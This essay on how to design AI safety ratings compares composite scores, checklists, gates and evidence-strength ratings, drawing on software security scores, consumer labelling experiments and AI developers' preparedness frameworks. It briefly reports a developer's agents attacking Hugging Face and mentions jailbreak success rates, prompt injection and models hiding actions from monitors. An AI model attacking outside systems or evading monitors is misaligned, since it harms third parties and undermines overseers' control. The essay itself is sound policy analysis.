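A project's score can also fail to show that evidence is missing. When there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a project follows a practice, Scorecard leaves that check out of the score to avoid penalising the project. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, found that this happened to the check for signed releases in almost 98% of the projects they studied on npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. Two projects with the same score may therefore have passed different sets of checks.

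The Best Practices Badge instead relies on a project's maintainers, who state whether the project meets each criterion on a list, justify their answers, and can earn a passing, silver or gold badge. A sceptical user can read the justification for a single criterion and dispute it. But the maintainers are assessing themselves, and filling in the form takes time. Scorecard doesn't need their cooperation, which is how *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) could draw on results for more than 950,000 packages.

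Scorecard also checks whether a project has a Badge. This is one of its low-risk checks, so the Badge's entire list of criteria and justifications accounts for about 2.4% of the overall score.

In an early study, Zahan and colleagues tested whether software packages with higher Scorecard scores had fewer reported security flaws. Across 2,422 npm and Python packages, each extra point on the overall score was associated with about 0.5 more reported flaws. The overall score explained only 4% of the variation in reported flaws between packages. The separate checks explained somewhat more, but at most 12%.

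Popularity may explain why packages with better security practices had more reported flaws, without the practices causing the flaws. Every package in the sample had at least one reported flaw, and the packages averaged 72 million downloads. Popular software attracts more people who look for flaws, and may also have more developers with time for good security practices.

The second study was much larger and found the opposite. Zahan and Williams looked at 146,951 npm projects and found that those with higher overall scores had fewer unfixed flaws, after accounting for age, size, popularity and number of contributors. They reported 1.4 fewer flaws for each extra point, but in the type of model they used, a coefficient of −1.4 would normally mean a fall of about 75% for each extra point.

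A more serious problem with this result is that the count of unfixed flaws came from Scorecard's own check, which is also part of the overall score. Unless the researchers removed that check from the total, some of the relationship exists only because the score includes the check. The study also found that high-scoring projects took longer on average to replace components with known flaws than similar low-scoring projects did.

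The separate checks were informative in this study too, with twelve of them together explaining 38% of the variation in unfixed flaws. The most useful were code review, active maintenance and protection of the main code branch. In the comparison of similar projects, code review was associated with more unfixed flaws and the other leading checks with fewer. Maintainers can't tell from a project's overall score what to improve.

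Neither study properly tests the Badge, because both treated it as one of many Scorecard checks. It wasn't among the strongest predictors in either. A fair test would need to compare projects by which of the Badge criteria they meet.

### Security ratings of companies

Commercial firms such as Bitsight rate the security of whole companies and sell the ratings to customers, insurers and investors. They mostly work from the outside, for example by scanning systems visible on the internet. This lets them rate companies that never agreed to it, but they can't see internal defences, and they may blame a company for a machine that belongs to someone else.

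Complaints about accuracy led the US Chamber of Commerce to publish its *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* in 2017. Under these principles, rating firms should explain their methods, and rated companies should be able to challenge a rating and supply corrections. The right to challenge a rating is useful only if the company can find out which data lowered it.

### What carries over to AI models

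CVSS is a poor model for an overall AI safety score because it rates a single flaw and has no rule for combining all the flaws in a product. The closest AI equivalent would be a severity score for one jailbreak. A score for a whole AI model is more like Scorecard, where good results on some checks can hide an alarming result on another.

Even for a single jailbreak, the CVSS questions don't fit well. An attacker can often expect a software flaw to work every time, whereas Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts. FIRST provides one answer, "present", for attacks that succeed only under certain conditions, so a jailbreak that works 2.9% of the time and one that works 60% of the time could get the same answer.

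The base metrics also describe qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time. AI models that people use through a developer's service are less stable, as SecureBio's repeated tests showed, so a score for a jailbreak would need a date and a model version.

The division of work in CVSS carries over better to AI. A publisher could score a model without filters, as Artificial Analysis does for open-weight models, and each buyer could then adjust the score for its own filters and uses. FIRST recommends that organisations check that their protections work before they lower a score, and an AI buyer would have to do the same. The survey of CVSS users suggests that many buyers would never adjust the score, so it has to be one that people can use unadjusted without much harm.

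A release committee could borrow more from SSVC, because it too has to choose between actions, such as releasing a model, restricting it to approved users or delaying it. A decision tree like SSVC's would commit the committee in advance to an action for each combination of findings. The committee would still need to agree on the findings.

CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so anyone can check whether high scores go to the flaws that attackers use. For AI models, much of the comparable evidence is in developers' private records of misuse, which outsiders would need to run the same check.

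## What experiments show about scores, grades and lists

Researchers can test how well a report works without records of real misuse, by giving some people a summary and others the separate items, then seeing which group judges better. Much of the dispute between supporters of scores and supporters of lists depends on that comparison, but nobody seems to have published one for AI safety. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how people read information about AI systems, but they compared other things, such as a short list with a long one.

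A good test would base both formats on the same information, use cases where the researchers know the right answer, and recruit participants similar to the intended readers. A buyer choosing a chatbot may decide in minutes and can switch later, whereas a release committee studies one model for days and may be unable to undo a mistake. Most of the existing evidence comes from people making quick choices, often about food or household devices.

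### Choosing an AI system by one rating or two

The closest experiment is about accuracy, not safety. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a patch of skin looked cancerous. Each time, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%.

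Each system had two ratings, one for accuracy and one for the quality of its training data. A third of the bad systems had an accuracy rating as high as the good ones, and only the data rating gave them away. Some participants saw neither rating, some saw accuracy alone, and a group of 30 saw both. When participants did hand over a question, this is how often they picked a bad system:

| Bad systems out of ten | No ratings | Accuracy only | Both ratings |
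|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | not tested |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | not tested |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7% |

The last row is weaker evidence for lists than it looks, because with nine bad systems, three of the four that had a high accuracy rating were bad. Somebody who picked one of those four at random would have got a bad system 75% of the time, so most of the failure came from the rating and not from the people reading it.

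The accuracy rating was also only one of two components, not a composite score. Good systems did well on both ratings, so any sensible composite would have ranked them first, and participants could have found them from that single number. The experiment therefore shows the danger of relying on a number that omits something important, which is a fair worry about a safety index that mostly measures refusals. It doesn't show that people choose better from separate items than from a total of those items.

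Participants who saw both ratings got about three more answers right in every ten than those who saw none. But they handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times out of ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The result gives buyers a reason to ask what a score leaves out, but it is less useful to a release committee, because comparing two ratings is much easier than weighing 20 claims with evidence on both sides.

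### How readily people trust a label

People will also follow a grade without knowing how it was calculated. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some of the products had a red, yellow or green light showing how well they met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants read a description of the criteria, but Pfeuffer didn't tell them how the seven results were combined into one colour.

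Trust, willingness to use the product and the price people would pay were all lowest with a red light, higher with yellow and highest with green. Pfeuffer had assigned the lights at random, so the colours carried no information about the products. Participants had no reason to suspect the labels and little other information, and buyers of real AI products are often in the same position. Those buyers could therefore trust a badly designed grade as readily as a good one.

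Products without a label got about the same ratings as products with a yellow light. If buyers of AI models react the same way, a developer that expects a red light is better off unrated, and a publisher should clearly show which companies declined to take part. Participants who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less, although Pfeuffer advises caution about this result.

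The study had no itemised version for comparison. An earlier experiment, Pfeuffer (2025), compared coloured lights with written labels that gave the same information about data security and privacy. The written labels produced more trust overall, but people would pay more for products with the lights. Neither format consistently conveyed the difference between a good product and a bad one better than the other. Other research on whether labels make people trust AI has had mixed results, according to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025).

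Labels for the security of internet-connected devices come in more varied formats. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, asked people to choose between imaginary security cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearable devices that differed in price and features. Each participant saw one of seven labels:

- a grade of A, D or G on a coloured scale
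- a seal of approval
- a list of good features, such as a long period of security updates
- the same list with a security icon
- a list of bad features, such as sharing personal information with other companies

People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except where the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for premium functions. The labels included a D, a G and a list of bad features, so at least some mediocre labels apparently made devices more attractive. Buyers may take any label as a sign that somebody has checked the product. A hurried reader could give the same undeserved credit to an itemised entry with a weak result.

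Johnson and colleagues measured how much a label attracts buyers in hypothetical purchases. To find out which format helps people choose a safer device, researchers would have to present the same facts about the same devices in every format and count the mistakes people make with each.

Buyers' preferences for a format may change once they have used one. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, surveyed 500 people about four label designs. At first, participants thought that labels with more information would help them more, but after comparing products, they moved towards designs that took less effort. A publisher of AI safety reports should therefore watch buyers use a draft before relying on their stated preference for more detail.

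### Food labels

The largest experiment comparing summaries with itemised information tested food labels. Egnell, Talati and colleagues recruited 12,015 people in 12 countries for *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (2018). Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, then ranked the same products again with one of five labels on the packet.

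All five labels improved people's rankings. The table shows each label's effect compared with Reference Intakes, a label that only gives numbers. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of a bigger improvement were three times as high as with Reference Intakes.

| Label | What it shows | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, people who remembered the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One overall grade, in colour | 3.07 | 3.64 |
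| Multiple Traffic Lights | A colour for each nutrient | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Health Star Rating | One overall grade, in stars | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each nutrient above a limit | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| Reference Intakes | Numbers for each nutrient | 1 | 1 |

Nutri-Score came first in every country. For cakes, the number of correct rankings rose by 229% with Nutri-Score, 143% with traffic lights and 17% with Reference Intakes. This is good evidence that a summary can help people with little time tell which product is best overall.

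The Health Star Rating, which is also a summary, did worse than the traffic lights, so the study doesn't show that every summary beats every list. Egnell and colleagues think colour explains part of the difference, since Nutri-Score and the traffic lights were the only labels with a colour scale. Whether people noticed the label also mattered. Fewer than half of the people shown the warning symbol remembered it, but among those who remembered their label, the symbol came second.

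The task also favoured a summary, because participants were asked which cake was healthiest overall, and an overall grade shows exactly that. If they had been shopping for somebody who must avoid salt, they could have found the answer in the traffic lights but not in Nutri-Score. A company whose AI agent reads emails from strangers has a similarly specific need, since it mainly needs the result for prompt injection.

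Egnell and colleagues also took the correct ranking as given. They define understanding as reading a label the way its designers intended, so people can understand a label perfectly even if its formula is wrong. Nutritionists agree at least somewhat on which cake is worse for you, but AI safety researchers disagree on which failures to count and how much each matters.

*Consumers' Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Talati, Egnell and colleagues, 2019) reports what the same 12,015 people thought of the labels. They rated the traffic lights, the itemised label, most favourably but ranked food better with the overall grade. This is another reason not to choose a format by asking readers which they prefer.

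### From understanding to behaviour

People who understand a label don't always act on it. The review *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System* found only three randomised trials that measured Nutri-Score's effect on real purchases. In one trial of 484 people in a university cafeteria, customers who learned about the grades were 10% more likely to buy a healthier item. But they didn't buy fewer unhealthy items, and their purchases contained more calories.

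Another trial, which Pierre Dubois and colleagues published in 2021, tested four labels in 60 French supermarkets. Nutri-Score did best, but it improved the average nutritional quality of labelled purchases by only about 0.14 points on a scale from −15 to 40. On average, the labels had about one seventeenth of the effect found in comparable laboratory studies.

*Labels Affect Food Choices, but in What Ways?* found no significant difference in average nutritional quality between the baskets of shoppers who saw Nutri-Score and those of shoppers who saw no label. People who saw labels bought about seven more products on average, most of them healthy, so their baskets contained more calories in total.

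AI buyers may behave similarly. They could read a safety index correctly and still choose a model for its price or coding ability. An experiment in which people rank models by safety would not show this, because it removes the other reasons for choosing a model.

Public grades might also work by pressuring the businesses they rate. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-related illness then fell by about 20%. Erlei and colleagues still cite hygiene report cards as a case where disclosure improved practices and moved customers to better restaurants.

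The effect on health now looks doubtful. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result with more data and found no clear benefit from grading. They attributed the apparent fall largely to a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had pushed up the number of cases before grading began.

This correction took 16 years to appear, even though restaurants should be easy to study, since there are thousands of them, inspectors visit regularly and hospitals count the patients. If a developer's models cause fewer incidents after it gets a poor grade, researchers will have far less data to tell whether the grade was the reason. The Los Angeles studies compared a grade with no grade, so they can't show whether posting the inspector's list of violations would have worked better.

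### Lists for people who must explain a decision

Auditors and compliance staff have to give reasons for their decisions, and two experiments by teams that included Nokia Bell Labs researchers tested documents meant to help them do this. The first, reported in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), gave people either a one-page card or a full report on an AI system. Both described the system's benefits, risks, safeguards and data, but the report was longer.

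The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each wrote two emails recommending or opposing a system, one using the card and one using the report. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used for each.

| Group | Email score, report | Email score, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
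|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The compliance experts wrote much better emails in about a quarter less time. This is the best available evidence against the complaint that itemised documents take too long to read, and it supports keeping each entry short. But both documents were itemised, so the experiment tested length and layout, not whether a list works better than a score. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and 42% of the compliance experts preferred the report.

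In the second experiment, *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tested itemised risk reports that software had drafted from descriptions of similar models and records of real incidents. The reports listed each risk with the uses it affected and ways to reduce it. Participants chose between two AI models for a media company, such as two that turn speech into subtitles, and explained why. They did this once with the itemised reports and once with the risk sections that the models' developers had written.

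The participants were 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. With the itemised reports, developers and designers named more risks and gave better explanations, and developers also suggested more ways to reduce the risks. The media professionals' explanations also improved, but the change was not statistically significant. Decisions did not take significantly longer with the itemised reports.

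Some of this improvement may have come from the content rather than the format, since the itemised reports contained risks that the developers' own sections left out. Rao and colleagues also argue that the itemised reports made people more cautious, citing a drop in confidence after reading them. But confidence fell with both kinds of report, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

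Neither experiment had a right answer. Bogucka and colleagues let participants either support or oppose a system, and Rao and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of models with no clear winner. An auditor can conclude that a clear list helps people give reasons, which makes a decision easier to challenge, but people can also argue well for the wrong model. To test accuracy, researchers could plant a serious fault in one model's results and count how many reviewers reject that model with each format.

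### Lower trust and better judgement

Lists of risks also make people trust AI less, which helps only if they trusted it too much before. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 people who read about using chatbots for health questions. Some saw only a generic disclaimer. The others went through cards that each covered a separate risk, and some cards explained why the risk arises or dealt specifically with health.

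People who saw the cards trusted chatbots less, by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Cards about health lowered trust further. The effect was larger among people who knew less about AI, who had trusted chatbots more to begin with. The cards didn't make participants more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot, though people who knew more about AI felt more confident after seeing them, and people who dislike analytical thinking felt less confident.

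Confident readers are not necessarily accurate, and the cards gave no evidence in the chatbots' favour. The difference between readers still matters, because the same list might help an auditor who knows the field but leave a small company's purchasing manager less sure what to do.

People can also become warier of an AI system but still follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three warnings with no warning in an experiment on 2,610 people who used a chatbot designed to flatter them. The two more specific warnings reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. An experiment on safety reports should therefore record how safe people think a model is, which model they choose and what they let it do.

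### Examiners and surgical teams

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall judgements for years. In many practical exams, an examiner watches a trainee treat a simulated patient, ticks off the correct steps on a checklist and gives a global rating of the overall performance. In 2015, Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues published a review of 45 studies that used both methods.

Two examiners who watched the same performance agreed about as well using checklists (reliability of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) as using global ratings (0.78). Global ratings were more consistent from one exam task to another (0.80, compared with 0.69 for checklists). The two methods also agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

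Examiners in these exams normally add up a checklist's ticks to get a composite score, so the review mostly compared a fixed formula with an expert's overall impression. The result is therefore weaker evidence against checklists than it first appears. The experts did well, which seems to conflict with Dawes's finding that people are bad at combining information. They may have done well because they could see things that no tick box recorded, such as whether a trainee did the right steps in a sensible order.

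The review gives a release committee only some reason to let experts make an overall judgement after they have gone through the evidence. It mainly shows that examiners are consistent, and a group of experts can be consistently wrong. Examiners also watch the whole performance and see many trainees, while a release committee sees a few tests of a model that may fail only in rare conditions.

The committee will also get little feedback on its decisions. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues found out after every decision whether they had been right, but those who saw no ratings still learned very little about how many of the systems were bad. A committee that approves a dangerous model may get no feedback for months, and if nothing goes wrong, it can't tell whether it judged well or was lucky.

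In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the improvement.

A much larger study, by David Urbach and colleagues, found a far smaller effect. It compared death rates at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after they adopted surgical checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance, and complications barely changed. The hospitals reported that their teams almost always completed the checklist, but, as the Nimrod inquiry found, a completed form doesn't show that anyone did the checks carefully.

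An AI developer could use this kind of list before a release to make sure somebody has tested the model with its filters off and recorded which version was used. But surgical lists only prompt people to take agreed steps, such as counting the sponges, so neither study tested whether a list helps people weigh evidence.

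## Designs that keep both a headline and the items

Publishers who compute a safety score already have the separate results behind it, so they can print both with little extra work. A hurried buyer can read the score, and an auditor can go straight to the evidence on one claim. In the experiments, an overall grade helped shoppers rank food, while a short itemised card helped compliance staff explain a recommendation. A report with both could help readers rank models and explain their recommendations.

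A report published without a headline will probably get one anyway. Gray Swan published no overall score, so journalists led with the results on cheating. A publisher who writes the headline can at least make sure it mentions the most serious finding.

The main danger is that a strong average covers a serious failure, so a good design needs some limit on compensation.

### Gates and worst-category ratings

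Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars for European buyers, awards up to five stars. Under its 2017 rules, a car needed a minimum percentage in each of four areas to earn each star, so its weakest area could cap the rating. That year, Fiat's Punto scored 51% for protecting adults, 43% for children, 52% for pedestrians and 0% for safety technology. It averaged about 37% but got no stars. Buyers could still look up the four percentages.

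In December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Under the plan, OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each category would have one rating before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI would release a model only if every category was medium or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if every category was high or lower.

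The framework's sample scorecard listed the tests behind each rating. One persuasion test was whether the model could write a phishing email that tricked employees into giving away their login details. A reader could therefore see the rating, the gate and the type of evidence in one document.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rates the model in four risk categories and uses the highest of these as the overall rating. GPT-4o was low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. An average would have been close to low. The difference didn't affect the decision to release the model, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated medium.

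OpenAI replaced this system in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies two thresholds, High and Critical, to three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company dropped "low" and "medium" because those levels had not affected how it ran the process. It also moved persuasion, the category that had determined GPT-4o's overall rating, out of the framework. An overall rating set by the worst category therefore depends heavily on which categories the framework includes.

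OpenAI now uses two reports in place of its scorecard, and together they are close to an itemised checklist combined with thresholds. The Capabilities Report, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as the renamed scorecard, assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report matches each way that severe harm could happen with the safeguards against it, and covers how well those safeguards work, what risk remains and any limitations of the information. OpenAI phrases its examples of safeguards as claims, such as that malicious users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.

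OpenAI's release rules now depend more on judgement. In 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk rating was medium or lower after safeguards. Now it can release a model that has crossed the High threshold if its leadership accepts that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final decision also depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

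In its November 2026 assessment, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Only Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement. A single rating based on the worst category would be Critical for both models and would hide that difference.

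OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows the evidence behind those levels. Under each category, it separates the tests that informed the threshold decision from those included only for information.

A gate is useful only if crossing it changes what people do, as in SSVC's decision tree. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools. It had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical.

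Outside groups can set minimum standards too. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI launched one alongside a ranking of models' safeguards. It warned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure.

### A score with its evidence attached

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough example of a score that readers can check. It rates 12 companies' safety policies against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it provides a score, quotations from the company's framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words, an average of about 130 per pair, so a reader can check a disputed score in a minute or so.

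The overall score is the average of four equally weighted areas. These are how well a company commits to finding risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governing the whole process. Four of the 12 companies show what the total leaves out:

| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
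| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |

xAI and NVIDIA have the same total, but xAI scores far lower on treating risks. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes from governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other areas shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

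Readers can also see why this ranking differs from others. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute both put DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A reader who thinks DeepMind's research should count for more than its wording can reasonably prefer another ranking.

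The evidence also helps readers look for bias. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 came third. The researchers disclose the connection, and a sceptic can check whether the quotations justify G42's 65 scores.

A company that successfully disputes its score on one criterion may not raise its total much. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total. The correction would matter more to a reader looking at that criterion.

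A score measures only what it was designed to measure, even when it is published with detailed evidence. Stelling and colleagues check whether a commitment is present, so a company can score well for setting a threshold that is far too high. They also assume that companies will keep their commitments, though they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. Their score for Anthropic covers a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The paper includes all of these details, but a reader who saw only "34%" would miss them.

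### Rating the evidence separately

A publisher could give one rating for a model's result and another for the strength of the evidence, as Samadi's template does with its separate confidence label. With a single score, two models that each refuse 95% of dangerous requests would be rated the same, even if one result came from the developer's own tests and the other from months of outside testing.

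In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A level describes how much confidence an audit can provide, so a company with a high level could still have a bad result.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security, has used a similar idea since the 1990s. It has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that evaluators checked the vendor's security claims more thoroughly, not that the product is harder to break into. Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, and Microsoft went on fixing serious flaws in it for years. A buyer could easily mistake "level 4" for a security grade. A publisher of AI ratings should therefore show how safe a model is and how thoroughly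 it was checked as two ratings, side by side and with clearly different names.

Separate ratings are most useful when a release committee decides in advance how strong the evidence must be for each claim. It might require outside testing for a claim about biological weapons but accept the developer's own tests for one about copyright. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the new version clearly better than the old one. But it argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance.

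The publisher shouldn't merge the rating for results with the rating for strength of evidence. If it multiplied them, a model with excellent results and weak evidence could get the same score as one with mediocre results and strong evidence, even though the first needs more testing and the second needs better safeguards.

Developers also control much of the access that auditors need to gather strong evidence. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports include little information about what access the auditors had, so many existing reports would be hard to rate on any such scale. A low evidence rating could at least give developers a reason to let auditors see more.

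### Scoring the items first

A release committee may do better to see the headline score after the individual items. In 1956, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that interviewers in the Israeli army were poor at predicting which recruits would succeed. He replaced their overall ratings with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than an intuitive judgement from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgement was also useful if interviewers made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

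With Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, Lovallo proposed in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* that company boards should work in a similar way. Applied to the release of an AI model, the procedure would have these steps:

1. The committee agrees on a handful of items before it sees any results.
2. A different person assesses each item and rates how strongly the evidence argues for or against release, leaving aside how important the item is.
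3. The committee reviews the ratings one at a time, and nobody comments on the overall decision.
4. Members see all the ratings together, discuss the model as a whole and vote.

It matters whether reviewers see the grade or the items first, because people form an overall view quickly and then tend to read ambiguous facts in a way that fits it. The rater effect among ESG agencies is an example. Committee members who see a C+ on the first page may let it influence how they rate every item. Their staff could easily prevent this by withholding the grade until members have rated the items.

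Lovallo advises boards to assess make-or-break items first, which makes them work much like gates. Lovallo also advises against explicit weights, because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition and because the criteria may interact. Dawes's research suggests that executives may be wrong to reject formulas. The second reason is better, because a model that is good at hacking and also hides its actions from monitors may be more dangerous than the two ratings suggest separately. The army results support using both an average and judgement, so a committee could rate the items, calculate a simple average, and discuss any large gap between that average and its own judgement.

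There is little direct evidence that the procedure improves decisions outside hiring. Lovallo describes a venture capital firm whose members said it saved time and believed it had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but measuring the effect would take years. A release committee makes fewer decisions, so the effect would be even harder to measure there.

### Readers who stop at the headline

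One objection to a combined format is that most people will read only the headline score. Many security teams use only the CVSS base score, and a journalist used Anthropic's C+ for a story about the "safest" AI company, even though the details behind both scores were public.

A publisher can put the worst finding in the headline. "C+, weakest on existential safety (D+)" is still short enough for a journalist to report in a sentence. If a model's overall rating is that of its worst category, "Critical: cybersecurity" is much more useful than "Critical". This doesn't make anyone read the evidence, but people who stop at the headline will know the main weakness.

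A capped rating lowers the overall grade when one area is very weak, so readers who look only at the grade will err on the side of caution. This is helpful for biological weapons, where a failure could harm people who never chose the model. It is less helpful for prompt injection, because a company whose agent reads only trusted internal files might reject a model that would suit it. Publishers should therefore cap ratings only for failures that are serious for almost everyone, and let buyers set their own minimums for the rest.

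### Who sets the minimum

A minimum score can determine a ranking as arbitrarily as a weight can. Suppose a publisher ranks the same three invented models by their mean score, but includes only those that refuse at least 78% of requests about biological weapons. This excludes model A, and C ranks above B. A minimum of 79% would also exclude C, so B would rank first.

OpenAI admitted in 2023 that the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework were "speculative". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed the framework but thought its Critical thresholds seemed too high, and warned that it relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies they assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the companies would accept. They also found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them.

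Supporters of gates can answer that every release decision involves a threshold, even if nobody writes it down. A published threshold is easier to criticise, and outsiders can see when a company weakens it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final version without them. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the two events were connected, but outsiders can raise the question only because the draft included the thresholds.

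The example also shows that a gate offers little protection if the company it restricts can remove it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the second. Euro NCAP's minimums are more credible because Euro NCAP doesn't make the cars it rates.

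### Noise and lost information

Gates and worst-category ratings are also sensitive to errors, because one wrong result can decide the outcome. Suppose a model is safe in every category, but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly putting it over the limit. With four categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 17 categories, the number of benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker, it would be about 58%.

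A publisher could reduce false alarms by requiring a minimum score on only three or four of the most serious risks, then ranking the models that pass by their mean score. The ranking would still reflect a model's other results, so it would also keep much of the information that a worst-category rating discards.

Testers can also repeat any test that a model fails. If a model is rejected only after failing the same test twice, the chance of a false alarm across four categories drops from 19% to about 1%. But a dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing a single test would have a 19% chance of passing at least one of two. Repeating a test also won't help if the test itself is faulty. A release committee should probably accept more false alarms on biological weapons, and allow retests where missing a danger would do little harm.
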